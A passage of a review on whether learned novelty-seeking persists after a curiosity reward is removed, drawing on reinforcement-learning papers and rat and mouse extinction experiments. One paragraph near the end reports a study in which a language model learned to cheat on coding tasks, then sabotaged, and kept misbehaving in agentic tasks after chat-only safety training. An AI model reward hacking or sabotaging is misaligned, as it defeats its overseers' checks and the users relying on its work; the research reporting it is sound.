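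Even so, curiosity affects the task values in their design. When the agent estimates what a situation is worth, it assumes that it will next take the action with the highest *combined* value, which may be an exploratory one. The task table therefore records how much task reward a curious agent would collect. If the parcel robot stands two steps from a desk worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the spot should be worth 0.81. If the robot habitually spends five steps looking into new rooms on the way, its task table will give the spot 0.9⁷, or 0.48. When the bonus is switched off, the robot stops valuing the new rooms, but it underrates the corridor until it has walked down it a few times without stopping. Two-table agents like those of Morere and Ramos have the same flaw, which evidently did them little harm.

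A decade later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave a neural network two value *heads*, or separate output layers, one to predict future task reward and the other to predict future bonus. The bonus comes from a second network trained to predict the output of a third, whose weights are random and never change. The second network predicts badly for screens unlike those it has trained on, so the size of its error serves as a measure of novelty. Agents with this bonus often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which most earlier agents had made little progress.

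Burda and colleagues used two heads because they treated the two rewards differently. They counted the task reward only within each game but the bonus across games, so that the agent would not avoid risks that could end the game. When they counted both rewards only within a game, two heads did no better than one. The agents in *TABX* (2026), a simulator of battles between teams, still compute the two streams separately and add them when they adjust the policy.

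Curiosity becomes hard to remove at the last step, because both streams train one policy, which has no separate curiosity head to delete. Deleting the curiosity head that predicts the bonus may even slow the fading. If the parcel robot works this way and its designer sets the bonus to 0 but leaves that head in place, the head predicts 1 at the next unfamiliar door, no bonus arrives, and the error of −1 makes the policy less likely to open doors. If the designer deletes the head as well, this error never occurs. The task head already accounts for the time the robot spends on detours, so another detour produces no error. The robot can then learn to skip doors only on the rare occasions when it walks past one and reaches the desk sooner. With γ at 0.99 and a desk worth 1, skipping a two-step detour increases its return by about 0.02.

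The two heads also share layers, so training the curiosity head has shaped the network that the task head uses. *When should agents explore?* (2021) describes an agent with a second head of this type and warns against comparing its scores directly with those of single-head agents, since the extra head can act as an additional learning target. This can help the agent, because a network that has learned to predict novelty may also have learned a lot about the layout of its world. But it has probably also learned to tell the new from the familiar, and that feature stays in the shared layers after the designer removes the head. If novelty coincided with task reward again, the agent would learn to value novelty faster.

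In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) use a bonus that depends partly on how different a screen is from the others in the same game, so it resets with every game and never runs out. The exploratory behaviour is therefore "directly encoded in the value function", they write, and cannot easily be turned off. To get around this, they trained a family of policies in one network, which receives, along with the screen, a code for the weight β that the current policy gives to the bonus. One policy has β = 0, and the designer switches curiosity off by selecting it. *Never Give Up* was the first agent to score above zero in the game *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-made features, averaging 8,400. Its successor, *Agent57* (2020), kept the family of policies.

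Choosing the policy with no bonus differs from deleting curiosity, because the curious policies remain in the network and changing one input brings them back. All the policies share weights and learn from a common memory filled mostly by the curious ones. The researchers consider this an advantage, since skills learned by exploring pass quickly to the policy that pursues only the task. The network also takes the latest bonus as an input, whichever policy is acting, so deleting the code that calculates the bonus would deprive even the policy without curiosity of information it had learned to use.

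*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) presents a more recent design that keeps the bonus out of the agent's main action values. The agent learns these values from the task reward, on the assumption that it will follow the best task action afterwards. This avoids the corridor problem described above. The bonus affects only the choice of action, as the agent takes the action with the highest sum of value and bonus. The bonus is computed from the errors of additional networks, each of which learns to match a random value function. These errors are large for actions the agent has never tried and can shrink to zero as it gains experience. Removing the bonus leaves the main values unchanged, but they still reflect the agent's earlier exploration because they are most accurate where curiosity led it.

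Sobol Mark and colleagues go further and discard the curious agent. It explores with a bonus, and then they train a new policy from scratch on all the data it collected, using only the task reward. Because the data are finite, the training is pessimistic, meaning that it gives lower value estimates to actions the data cover poorly. In one of their examples, the demonstrations lead over a wall to an apple, and a visit-count bonus leads the agent to discover a way underneath. The curious agent still takes a roundabout route, while the new policy goes to the apple efficiently. Across their main experiments, adding this retraining step raised average performance by 14 to 26 per cent, and by 165 per cent on two sparse locomotion tasks.

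A retrained policy has never received a curiosity reward, so it has not learned to value novelty, although it learns from experiences the curious agent chose. For the parcel robot, this would mean training a blank machine on the robot's travel log with the bonuses removed. This requires a second round of training, which Sobol Mark and colleagues consider less demanding than collecting new data in many practical settings. Retraining would be much less attractive for an agent that has learned continuously for years, like the AGI Byrnes has in mind.

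### Fading the bonus out

Designers can avoid a sudden change by reducing the bonus gradually, which they call annealing. In *Reinforcement Learning with World Model*, Liu, Gu and Liu (2020) rewarded their agent for errors in predicting what would happen next, and lowered the weight of that reward to zero during training. They wanted the agent to explore early and concentrate on performance later.

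Annealing the bonus does not make the learned value of novelty disappear sooner than removing the bonus all at once. Suppose the parcel robot's bonus falls by 0.01 with each unfamiliar door, from 1 to 0 over a hundred doors, with a learning rate of 0.1 as before. The robot's value for such doors trails the bonus by about 0.1, so it is still about 0.1 at the hundredth door. If the robot had lost the whole bonus at once, the value would have fallen to that level after 22 doors. Annealing helps with the task because it gives the agent time to find the task reward while it still has a reason to explore.

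Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tested a schedule of this type on 61 Atari games for comparison with their own method. An agent with the novelty bonus of Burda and colleagues at a constant weight scored 0.49 against an agent with no bonus, on a measure where 0.5 means that neither tends to beat the other, so the bonus gave no overall advantage. Annealing the weight, by lowering it steadily to a set minimum, gave better overall results than keeping it constant. In the games where exploration is hard, however, the annealed agent averaged 384 on a scale relative to the agent without a bonus, compared with 427 for the agent with a constant weight. Both figures are very uncertain, with ranges from about 85 to over 750, so the difference is at most a hint that the bonus faded too soon in some games.

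Their own method adjusts the balance automatically. It trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on the task reward plus the bonus. If the curious policy collects less task reward than the other, the method raises the weight on the task reward, and if it collects more, the method lowers that weight. The method scored 0.65 against the agent without a bonus and 0.59 against the fixed schedule. The weight on the task reward rose during training in most games but fell in some. In *Carnival*, performance jumped near the end of training, just as the method gave exploration more weight.

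This bears on Byrnes's worry about when to switch curiosity off, because even in video games the right moment differed from game to game, and in a few it had not arrived by the end of training. The method gives the task reward more weight relative to the bonus but never removes the bonus, so the curious policy keeps receiving it. A designer could keep the task policy and discard the curious one, but the two share the layers that process the image. Chen and colleagues noticed that improving one policy could damage the other through these layers, and added a training goal to prevent it.

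Some bonuses are meant to fade by themselves. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) analyse a bonus equal to the information an observation gives the agent about how its environment works, and prove that it converges to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment. A bonus for prediction errors is not guaranteed to fade, because a screen showing random patterns would keep producing errors forever. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus may steer the trained policy away from the best solution.

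A bonus of this sort does not save the designer the trouble of removing it. It leaves the parcel robot's preference for novelty intact, because the robot has never entered a new room without being rewarded. If the owner moves the robot to another building, it will open doors as readily as it did at the start, and the bonus will reward it for doing so.

In environments that keep changing, designers have a reason to choose a bonus that never runs out. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared a bonus that counts visits over the agent's whole life with one that restarts the count in each episode. The agents had to cross a series of rooms with deadly lava for walls. When the map was always the same, the average reward was 0.99 with the lifelong bonus and 0.83 with the episodic one. When every episode had a new map,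 it was 0.00 with the lifelong bonus and 0.87 with the episodic one. A general-purpose agent will constantly meet new environments, and if its designers choose the episodic bonus for that reason, its novelty-seeking will keep being rewarded until someone removes the bonus.

Researchers have begun to use such bonuses to train language models as agents. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a test in ScienceWorld, a text-based world of school science experiments, where the agent had to mix paints to get a certain colour. Halving or doubling the bonus, or replacing it with the one from Burda and colleagues, changed the speed and steadiness of learning, but the final score was similar. Without any bonus, learning levelled off at a lower score. The authors suggest that the bonus kept the model from settling into a narrow set of behaviours.

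"Removing" the bonus here means training the agent without it from the start. The result indicates that curiosity helped the agent learn, as Byrnes would expect of a beginner, but it doesn't show what happens to an agent that has had the bonus and loses it. Machine-learning papers often use the word this way, so readers have to check each time whether an agent lost its bonus or never had one.

Removing the bonus can also leave the agent's best policies unchanged. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for a task in which an agent has to reproduce a dictated sequence. The more of the sequence the agent gets right, the more it gets to see, so any non-negative bonus that depends only on what the agent has seen so far rewards the same behaviour as the task. In the version where the reward comes only at the end, the result holds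 provided that the agent does not discount later rewards too heavily.

Training with an exploration bonus can also teach an agent something other than investigation. In a small example by Viteri and colleagues, every policy that maximizes the bonus over a horizon of 64 steps or more skips an available inspection. Removing such a bonus would not reduce the agent's curiosity, because the bonus never produced any.

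### Curiosity first, the task afterwards

The experiments closest to Byrnes's proposal come from research on pretraining. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark in which agents train first on a curiosity reward alone and then on a task reward alone. The agents controlled a simulated two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm. They trained for up to two million steps on one of eight curiosity rewards, some for prediction errors, some for reaching varied situations and some for acquiring distinct skills. The researchers then replaced the curiosity reward with the reward for one of twelve tasks, such as standing, running or reaching for a target, and trained the agents for 100,000 more steps.

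This setup can show what happens when a curiosity reward ends, although nobody designed it for that purpose. The reward stopped at a known moment, and the agents continued learning afterwards. They kept the weights of their policy, their value function and, if they learned from images, their image encoder. The researchers emptied the replay memory at the changeover, so no old bonuses remained in it.

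The best methods reached 40 to 70 per cent of the score an agent gets by training on the task for two million steps. The retrained agents had thus largely turned to the task within a twentieth of the time they had spent on curiosity. Any remaining preference for novelty did not stop them from learning to walk or reach.

Laskin and colleagues also trained agents without pretraining, starting from random weights, on the same tasks for the same 100,000 steps. When the agents received exact positions and speeds, those without pretraining did about as well as most of the pretrained ones. Persistent novelty-seeking should have held the pretrained agents back, but on average either it did not or the skills they had learned made up for it. When the agents had to learn from camera images, those without pretraining did worse. The researchers take this as a sign that learning to see is an important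 benefit of pretraining.

There is also some evidence that pretraining can hinder an agent. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining brought no improvement or made the agent worse, which Laskin and colleagues regard as perhaps the biggest weakness of the methods. They do not establish the cause, but one possibility is the value function. An agent that has received a bonus of 1 at every step, with γ at 0.99, will have learned values of around 100 for the situations it tended to visit. When the task reward takes over, the agent has to lower those values before they stop distorting its choices. But longer pretraining could also narrow the agent's movements or make its network less able to learn, and a single score is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

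The switch in *URLB* also gives the agents something new to pursue right away. Novelty-seeking therefore probably fades faster in these experiments than it would in a robot that loses its curiosity reward while its task reward stays as rare as before, since that robot has less to draw it away from its old behaviour. Laskin and colleagues also warn that agents trained without any task reward may develop policies that do not match what people intend.

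Some later work tries to prevent the loss of exploratory behaviour. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) proposes an add-on that retrieves exploratory behaviour from the agent's past during task training, on the grounds that some of it helps the agent learn the new task quickly. This suggests that ordinary task training does not preserve such behaviour. But the add-on is meant to save behaviour that is useful for the task, so it does not show how long useless exploration persists. The scores in *URLB* cannot show this either, because an arm that still makes an occasional pointless movement may score the same as one that is merely bad at reaching.

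## Why extinction in animals suppresses behaviour without erasing it

A simple temporal-difference agent stores one number for the value of a situation. If that number falls from 1 to 0.12, the agent has no record that it was ever higher. Animals evidently retain more, because a response that has died out can return without retraining. Ivan Pavlov first noticed this when extinguished responses recovered over time. Quirk and Mueller (2008) conclude from this and later findings that extinction is new learning that inhibits the old learning without removing it.

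The animals in these experiments worked for food or alcohol, or learned to fear a shock. None worked for novelty. Other experimenters have rewarded novelty and then stopped.

### How the response comes back

Psychologists call the return of an extinguished behaviour after a rest *spontaneous recovery*. In *Disinhibition and spontaneous recovery of response decrements produced by free reinforcement*, Boakes and Halliday trained rats to press a bar for a reward, then either stopped the reward or delivered it regardless of what the rats did. Pressing fell in both cases. It consistently recovered after extinction, especially when the sessions were long, but showed little sign of recovery in the rats that received free rewards. The equivalent for an artificial agent would be to give the old bonus at random moments for a while, though this only postpones the removal of the reward.

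A change of place can immediately bring back an extinguished response, an effect known as *renewal*. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) gave 32 hungry rats five daily half-hour sessions in which pressing a lever earned a food pellet about every 30 seconds. One kind of chamber had striped walls and smelled of pine cleaner, and the other was plain and smelled of lemon. The lever then produced no food for four sessions, which half the rats had in the chamber where they had trained and half in the other kind. On the last day, each rat spent ten minutes in each chamber with the lever, which still produced no food.

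The rats that had gone through extinction in the second chamber pressed the lever more than ten times as much when they returned to the first. The rats that had stayed in one chamber throughout pressed 67 per cent more when they moved to the other, where the lever had never produced food. All 32 rats pressed more outside the chamber where they had gone through extinction.

Tripling the number of extinction sessions in a second experiment reduced pressing overall but did not detectably weaken its return. A third experiment used separate chambers for training, extinction and testing, and 15 of 16 rats pressed more in the testing chamber than in the extinction chamber. Bouton and colleagues had considered that rats moved to a relatively unfamiliar chamber for extinction might learn that pressing goes unrewarded in unfamiliar chambers, which would have kept pressing low in the testing chamber.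 That lesson would be useful for an agent that is supposed to lose interest in novelty, but the rats did not learn it well enough to prevent pressing from returning. However, each rat had already spent one session in each chamber, so the chambers were not entirely new.

Renewal doesn't always occur. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, rats that had training and extinction in one chamber responded less in a different one. Furlong, Pan and Corbit (2015), in *The effects of compound stimulus extinction and inhibition of noradrenaline reuptake*, found no reliable renewal when lights and sounds signalled that pressing a lever would earn alcohol, but did find it when the lever was the only cue. According to *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization* (2012), more original training made renewal stronger, both in the training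 chamber and in a third one. This is relevant to an agent that has received a curiosity reward for years, because it has had a great deal of training.

Giving an animal the reward for free can also revive an extinguished response, an effect called *reinstatement*. Mason, Bernal-Gamboa and Nieto (2021), in *El restablecimiento de conductas operantes es reducido por el procedimiento de reactivación*, trained 16 rats to press a lever for food over five days, ran three days of extinction and then tested the rats immediately. The next day, the rats spent 15 minutes in the chamber with the lever withdrawn and received about 30 pellets regardless of what they did. A day later the lever was returned, and the rats pressed it more than in the first test, though it still produced no food. Pressing returned less in the eight rats whose extinction had begun each day with three minutes at the lever, followed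 by a 20-minute break.

Every rat received the free pellets, and the second test came two days after the first, so time alone may explain part of the increase. Mason and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment that avoids this problem. Baker, Steinwald and Bouton put one group of rats in the chamber with free food and another with none, and only the rats given free food resumed pressing.

Free food seems to act partly as a reminder. Franks and Lattal (1976), in *Antecedent reinforcement schedule training and operant response reinstatement in rats*, trained three rats on two schedules. One gave food on average for every twentieth press, so the rats pressed fast, while the other gave food only for presses that followed a 30-second pause, so they pressed slowly. After extinction, a free pellet every 30 seconds revived faster pressing if the rats had last been on the fast schedule. Abiero, Ali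 and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome-selective reinstatement is predominantly context-independent*, gave rats two levers, one for pellets and one for sugar solution. After two days of extinction, a free pellet revived pressing on the pellet lever and free sugar revived pressing on the sugar lever, whichever chamber the rats were tested in. In earlier work they build on, a free pellet still shifted rats' choices towards the pellet lever when the rats were thirsty instead of hungry and so had less use for dry food.

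If a robot learned this way, a single curiosity reward given by mistake, perhaps because an old version of the code ran for a day, might start it opening doors again.

Finally, animals often relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it, as the mice in the work of Jeong and colleagues did when their rewards resumed. An agent with a single value relearns only slightly faster. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parcel robot needs 22 rewarded doors to raise its value for unfamiliar doors from 0 to 0.9. After 20 unrewarded doors lower the value to 0.12, it needs 21 rewarded doors to return to 0.9.

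### What the simple rule cannot reproduce

The temporal-difference rule changes a value only when the agent experiences something relevant. A robot stored for a week keeps the same values, so the rule cannot produce spontaneous recovery.

It accounts for renewal better if the agent adds up weights for the features of a situation, as in the earlier example of the east wing. Suppose a rat's value for pressing is the sum of a weight for the lever and a weight for the chamber. Both weights start at 0 and change at the same rate, so after training in chamber A each is 0.5. If extinction takes place in chamber B, the lever's weight falls to 0.25 and B's falls to −0.25, so they add up to zero. Back in A, the rat's value for pressing is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The table compares such calculations with what the rats did.

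| Chambers for training, extinction and test | Calculated value in the extinction chamber | Calculated value in the test chamber | What the rats did in the test chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | 0 | 0.75 | Pressed over ten times as much as in B |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.25 | 15 of 16 pressed more than in B |
| A, A, B | 0 | 0 | Pressed 67 per cent more than in A |

The rule gets the first two rows right and the last one wrong, because extinction in the training chamber brings both weights to zero, so the rule predicts no return of pressing. The rats had received a few free pellets in every chamber before training, which might have given B a small positive weight and could explain the last row. But in a fourth experiment, Bouton and colleagues tested the related idea that a chamber's weight contributes to the return of pressing. For every extinction session in B, some rats also spent four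 sessions in A with the lever withdrawn and no food. By the rule, this should have removed the weight for A and cut the value on returning there from 0.75 to 0.25. However, these rats pressed about as much on their return as rats without the extra sessions.

The rule also gives the extinction chamber a negative weight, as though the chamber itself predicted that the outcome would not occur. Several experiments with Pavlovian cues have tested for this effect without finding it. Bouton and colleagues think it more likely that the animal uses the chamber to work out which of two things it has learned currently applies.

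Pan and colleagues tried to repair the rule with their separate positive and negative weights, and *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* defends other modified versions. It contrasts these with Bouton's theory that animals tested at a different time or place from extinction retrieve the memory of the original training more easily than the memory of extinction. That theory plausibly explains many findings, but nobody had yet given it a mathematical form, which made it hard to test.

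### Learners that infer a hidden cause

Another possibility is that the animal treats the situation as new when the reward stops, and learns its value separately. Redish, Jensen, Johnson and Kurth-Nelson proposed a model of this kind in 2007. It combines ordinary temporal-difference learning with a process that sorts experiences into states by place, cue, reward and time since the last reward. If an experience fits no existing state, the model creates a new one, and it does so more readily after a run of negative prediction errors. Extinction therefore gives the new state a low value and leaves the old state's high value unchanged. When the animal returns to the training chamber, it recognises the old state and responds again.

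Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010), in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, found two faults in this model. It gives new states a value of zero, so it cannot explain why responding returns in a chamber the animal has not learned about. It also creates new states only when reward falls short of what the animal expected, so it cannot explain why the context matters when a reward arrives unexpectedly.

Their own model treats the problem as statistical inference. The learner assumes that a hidden cause, such as "the experimenter is giving food today", produces everything it observes on a trial, and it has to work out which cause is active. Before taking the details of the trial into account, it judges the probabilities to be

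P(old cause k) = N_k / (t + α) and P(new cause) = α / (t + α),

where t is the number of trials so far, N_k is the number of them that the learner has put down to cause k, and α sets how readily it expects new causes. It then adjusts these probabilities by how well each cause fits what it has just observed.

If a rat has had 20 trials in chamber A in which food accompanied a tone, and α = 0.1, the value Gershman and colleagues used, the starting probability of a new cause is 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5 per cent. If the tone now sounds in chamber B and no food comes, the old cause fits badly and the probability of a new one rises to about 18 per cent. If the learner does attribute this trial to a new cause, it will attribute an identical trial afterwards to the same cause with a probability of about 83 per cent, so the new cause soon accounts for most extinction trials. In a simulation with 50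 such trials, the response returned in A, where the old cause was again more likely, and also in a third chamber, where the learner divided the probability between the two causes.

If the rat stays in chamber A when the food stops, the first unrewarded trial raises the probability of a new cause to only about 1 per cent, and later trials don't raise it further. The learner attributes the missing food to the old cause and averages all the trials together, so its original estimate slowly falls. After 50 unrewarded trials, it expects food about 29 per cent of the time.

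This matters for a deleted curiosity reward because the parcel robot's building looks the same after the deletion. A robot that learned as in Gershman and colleagues' model would therefore revise its old estimate of what new rooms are worth, and less of the old value would survive. One that learned as in Redish's model might start a new record, because repeatedly getting less reward than expected is enough to prompt one, and the old value would survive intact. The rats that had training and extinction in the same chamber give some support to the second possibility, since they still pressed more in a different chamber.

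Some learners may be unable to infer new causes. Rats do not show renewal if both training and extinction take place before they are about 22 days old. Gershman and colleagues reproduce this by setting α to zero, which forces the model to attribute everything to one cause. They explain the loss of renewal after damage to the hippocampus in the same way, although other studies with different kinds of damage found renewal intact. An ordinary temporal-difference agent with a single value for novelty resembles the young rat, and extinction overwrites what the agent has learned.

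The hidden-cause account also suggests that learned behaviour is less likely to return if a reward is withdrawn gradually. In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, animals first learned that a tone predicted a shock. Making the shocks steadily rarer during extinction prevented fear from returning, both after a delay and after a new shock. Stopping the shocks abruptly or making them steadily more frequent did not. On this account, an abrupt change makes the animal infer a new cause, so the old one keeps its association with the shock. After a gradual change, the animal has no reason to infer a new cause and revises the old association instead. Annealing a curiosity bonus does not make the learned value vanish sooner in a temporal-difference agent, but it might make the loss more permanent in a brain-like agent. However, the evidence concerns fear, and the experimenters made the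 shock less frequent, whereas designers usually shrink the bonus.

None of this explains spontaneous recovery unless the model also represents time. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes an early theory that does so by treating a cue, such as a tone, as many small elements that change at random over time. Extinction affects the elements present at that point, and others that carried the original learning may reappear a week later.

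### Rewards that come only now and then

Animals that were rewarded only some of the time usually take longer to give up when the reward stops. Psychologists call this the *partial-reinforcement effect*. Song and Fellous saw it in rats that had learned that only half the tweezers held food. Curiosity rewards are irregular too, so the effect could make learned novelty-seeking last unusually long.

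One explanation is that the animal has to notice that rewards have stopped, which is harder when they were rare. If the parcel robot used to get a reward at every unfamiliar door, a single door without one is already unusual. If it got a reward at half of them, it would take five unrewarded doors in a row before the chance of such a run under the old conditions fell below 5 per cent. If it got a reward at one in ten, it would take 29.

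A second explanation is that animals respond less when conditions stop resembling those of training, which psychologists call *generalization decrement*. Extinction is new to an animal that was always rewarded, but one that often went without has already been through long runs of failure and learned that a reward can follow them. Learning this requires some memory of recent outcomes, which many artificial agents have. An AGI that had spent years on research might have learned that a long dull stretch often comes before a discovery, and would then keep looking through an even longer one.

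The psychologist Abram Amsel offered a third explanation, based on emotion. A missing reward frustrates the animal, and an animal that sometimes receives a reward after being frustrated learns to keep going when frustrated. It's hard to see how this would apply to an agent without something like frustration, and the same goes for the arousal signal that Song and Fellous propose. *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction*, Bouton's review of extinction with Pavlovian cues, considers four possible causes of extinction, including the detection of a new reward rate and generalization decrement. It finds that the evidence fits models that emphasise generalization.

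If this is right, making a curiosity reward gradually rarer could make novelty-seeking slower to fade, because the agent would get used to going without the reward. But the gradual-extinction experiments suggest that the novelty-seeking would also be less likely to return.

### More activity just after the reward stops

When a lever stops delivering food, an animal sometimes presses it more before pressing it less, much as a person may press a lift button several times in quick succession when the lift doesn't arrive. Psychologists call this an *extinction burst*. It may come from frustration, or the animal may simply have more time to press because it isn't eating.

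The experiments described here are poorly suited to detecting a brief burst of responding. Bouton and colleagues reported averages over half-hour sessions, so a burst of a minute or two might not show up. Weber and colleagues withdrew the lever after every press and offered it only 75 times a day, so their rats could not have pressed faster and faster.

Behaviour also becomes more varied during extinction. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, only the middle lever in a row produced food, and rats learned to press mostly that lever and its neighbours. When the food stopped, they spread their presses more widely. Back in the training chamber, they briefly returned to the old pattern before spreading out their presses again.

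Some artificial agents would also behave more variably. Many choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(V/τ), where V is the option's value and τ, the temperature, sets how random the choices are. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the parcel robot can open an unfamiliar door, worth 1, or do one of three other things worth 0.2 each. It opens the door 95 per cent of the time. After ten unrewarded doors, the door's value is 0.35 and the robot opens it only 41 per cent of the time. This is not an extinction burst, because the robot opens fewer doors, but it more often does things it rarely did before, and some of them may take it to unfamiliar places. A greedy robot, which always chooses the option with the highest value, would still open the door every time.

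Someone who checks an agent in the first hours after its curiosity reward is removed could therefore see more exploration than before and conclude that the removal had failed. If they check some weeks later, in the place where the agent stopped exploring, they could see little exploration and wrongly conclude that its novelty-seeking was gone.

### An agent that is incurious only where it was retrained

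Suppose a company deletes the curiosity reward from its parcel robots and runs them at a test site until they ignore unfamiliar doors. If the robots learn as rats do, the test site corresponds to the extinction chamber. The robots should start opening unfamiliar doors again when they return to the buildings where they used to earn the reward, and to a lesser extent in buildings they have never seen. A rat can stay in the chamber where it learned that the lever no longer works, but an agent that seeks out unfamiliar places leaves the place where it learned that novelty is no longer rewarded.

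Each time a robot's novelty-seeking returns in a new setting, it should fade again because exploring no longer earns a bonus, unless the new rooms turn out to be useful. By contrast, Bouton and colleagues point out that one cigarette can lead a smoker back to the habit because it still delivers nicotine.

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, found a similar dependence on setting in a language model. The researchers let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks during training, and it went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. After ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations, it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model acts through tools over many steps. The trait was misbehaviour rather than novelty-seeking, and the safety training rewarded better behaviour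 instead of simply stopping a reward. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked. The nearest equivalent in animals is extinction in several places, which an earlier study by Bouton and others found does not necessarily make relapse less likely.

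## Experiments that took the reward out of novelty

In an ideal animal version of the parcel robot's situation, the experimenter would take an animal that seeks out new things because novelty itself rewards it, and switch off only that reward. The animal would still encounter new things, get food and other rewards as before, and keep learning. No study described here meets all of these conditions, but several come close on at least one.

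### Animals that work for lights and sounds

Mice and rats will press a lever or poke their snouts into a hole when the only reward is a flash of light or a noise. Researchers call this sensory reinforcement, or *operant sensation seeking* when they vary the stimuli to keep them interesting. Because these stimuli meet no bodily need, they are the closest thing to a curiosity reward that a laboratory can easily turn on and off.

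Rewards such as a light quickly lose their effect. In *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) report that when they first gave rats hour-long sessions every day, the rats poked less from day to day. They later let the rats get used to the chamber beforehand, kept sessions short and left longer gaps between them, because a light regains some of its appeal during a break. Rats that could earn a light about every six minutes poked more than rats that earned one with every poke, whereas hungry animals usually work harder when food comes more often. Moving the light from the front of the chamber to the back revived the poking, so the rats had lost interest in that light and were not simply tired.

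This fading, called habituation, resembles the shrinking bonus that Viteri and colleagues analyse, except that a count of visits does not recover overnight. Habituation also complicates any test of what happens when the reward stops, since an animal may press less because the light has become dull, not because it has learned that pressing is useless. Varied stimuli reduce the problem. Dickson and Mittleman (2020), in *Stimulus Complexity and Mouse Strain Drive Escalation of Operant Sensation Seeking*, tested 91 mice from two inbred strains for an hour a day over 26 days. In one group, a press set off lights that flashed at a random speed for a random time. In another, it briefly retracted the levers, and in a third it did both. By the end of the experiment, mice that got both effects pressed faster and faster as the hour went on, while those that got only lights pressed at a steady rate.

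A control group that got no stimuli pressed the working lever and the dummy lever about equally, so the pressing depended on the stimuli. But these mice had never had the reward, and the difference between never having a reward and losing it matters as much here as in machine learning. The same limit applies to the genetic work in *Operant Sensation Seeking Requires Metabotropic Glutamate Receptor 5 (mGluR5)* (Olsen, Childs and colleagues, 2010). Mice born without this receptor barely worked for lights and sounds but pressed normally for food. Olsen and colleagues had earlier found that mice without one type of dopamine receptor never learn to work for such stimuli, though they do learn to work for food. An animal's reward for sensory events is therefore at least partly separate from its reward for food, much as a program's curiosity term is separate from its task term.

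*Effects of isolation housing stress and mouse strain on intravenous cocaine self-administration* (Leonardo, Brunty and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment in which mice had the reward and then lost it. The researchers gave 93 female mice 21 daily two-hour sessions in which pressing one lever set off randomly varied flashes and briefly retracted both levers. Pressing the other lever did nothing. In the next session, pressing no longer produced any stimuli, but everything else stayed the same.

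When the lever no longer turned on the lights, the mice pressed it 43 per cent less. They also pressed the dummy lever 29 per cent less, which suggests that the lights had made them more active in general and that part of the drop came from losing that stimulation. The ratio of presses on the two levers fell by only about a fifth. Mice that had pressed more in the last rewarded session also tended to press more without the reward (correlation 0.93).

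More than half of the pressing thus survived two hours without any reward. That is a much slower decline than the parcel robot's, whose value for unfamiliar doors fell to 0.12 after 20 unrewarded tries, while these mice typically pressed hundreds of times per session. If pressing simply follows the learned value, a drop of 43 per cent implies a learning rate somewhere around 0.001 to 0.003. The pressing may have lasted longer because the mice were used to some failures, since a press made while the lights were still flashing earned nothing. There was only one session, so nobody knows when the mice would have stopped.

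Some of the mice may have kept looking for the lights much later. After surgery, they could press for cocaine, and the lever that had produced the lights was gone. One strain, DBA/2J, pressed the dummy lever more than the cocaine lever, and Leonardo and colleagues think these mice were trying to get the lights back. This is plausible, because the dummy lever had retracted and the lamp above it had flashed with every sensory reward. But cocaine makes mice restless, so some of the pressing may have been aimless.

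The lever for lights then returned, and the mice could choose between lights and cocaine. DBA/2J mice dropped from about 2,000 presses for lights per session before the surgery to about 95, and the other strain dropped from 726 to 156. So the strain that had worked harder for sensory stimuli gave them up more completely when a stronger reward was available. Some of the drop may have come from the tether that delivered the cocaine or from the earlier session without lights. Still, the result fits the evidence from *URLB*, in which agents turned quickly from curiosity to a task with high rewards.

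The session without lights only partly matches removing a curiosity reward. The mice did lose a reward for sensory novelty, but this was ordinary extinction, in which the new events disappeared along with the reward.

Gancarz, Hagarty and colleagues (2023), in *Operant novelty seeking predicts cue-induced reinstatement following cocaine but not water reinforcement*, first measured how eagerly each of 90 male rats poked for varied lights and tones. They then trained 42 of the rats to work for cocaine and the other 48 to work for water, withheld the reward until the poking died down, and tested whether a light that had accompanied the reward would revive it. Among the cocaine rats, the keenest novelty-seekers responded most to the light, with a correlation of 0.51, but they did not poke more than the others when the reward and the light were both missing. Among the water rats, the keenest novelty-seekers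 kept poking more when the water stopped, but they responded no more than the others to the light.

The researchers never tested what happens when novelty stops being rewarded, so these results are not evidence that novelty-seeking itself resists extinction. The correlations suggest that an animal's liking for novelty can go with persistence in seeking something else, and that the form of this persistence depends on the reward. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the differences between rats.

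### Switching off the reward signal

Experimenters can get closer to editing a reward function by leaving the environment alone and triggering the brain's reward signal directly. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice cut their pressing as soon as the laser stopped and resumed their old rate when it came back. The researchers had no group of mice pressing for food as a comparison, and they write that there is "no convincing explanation" for why pressing for food usually declines more slowly.

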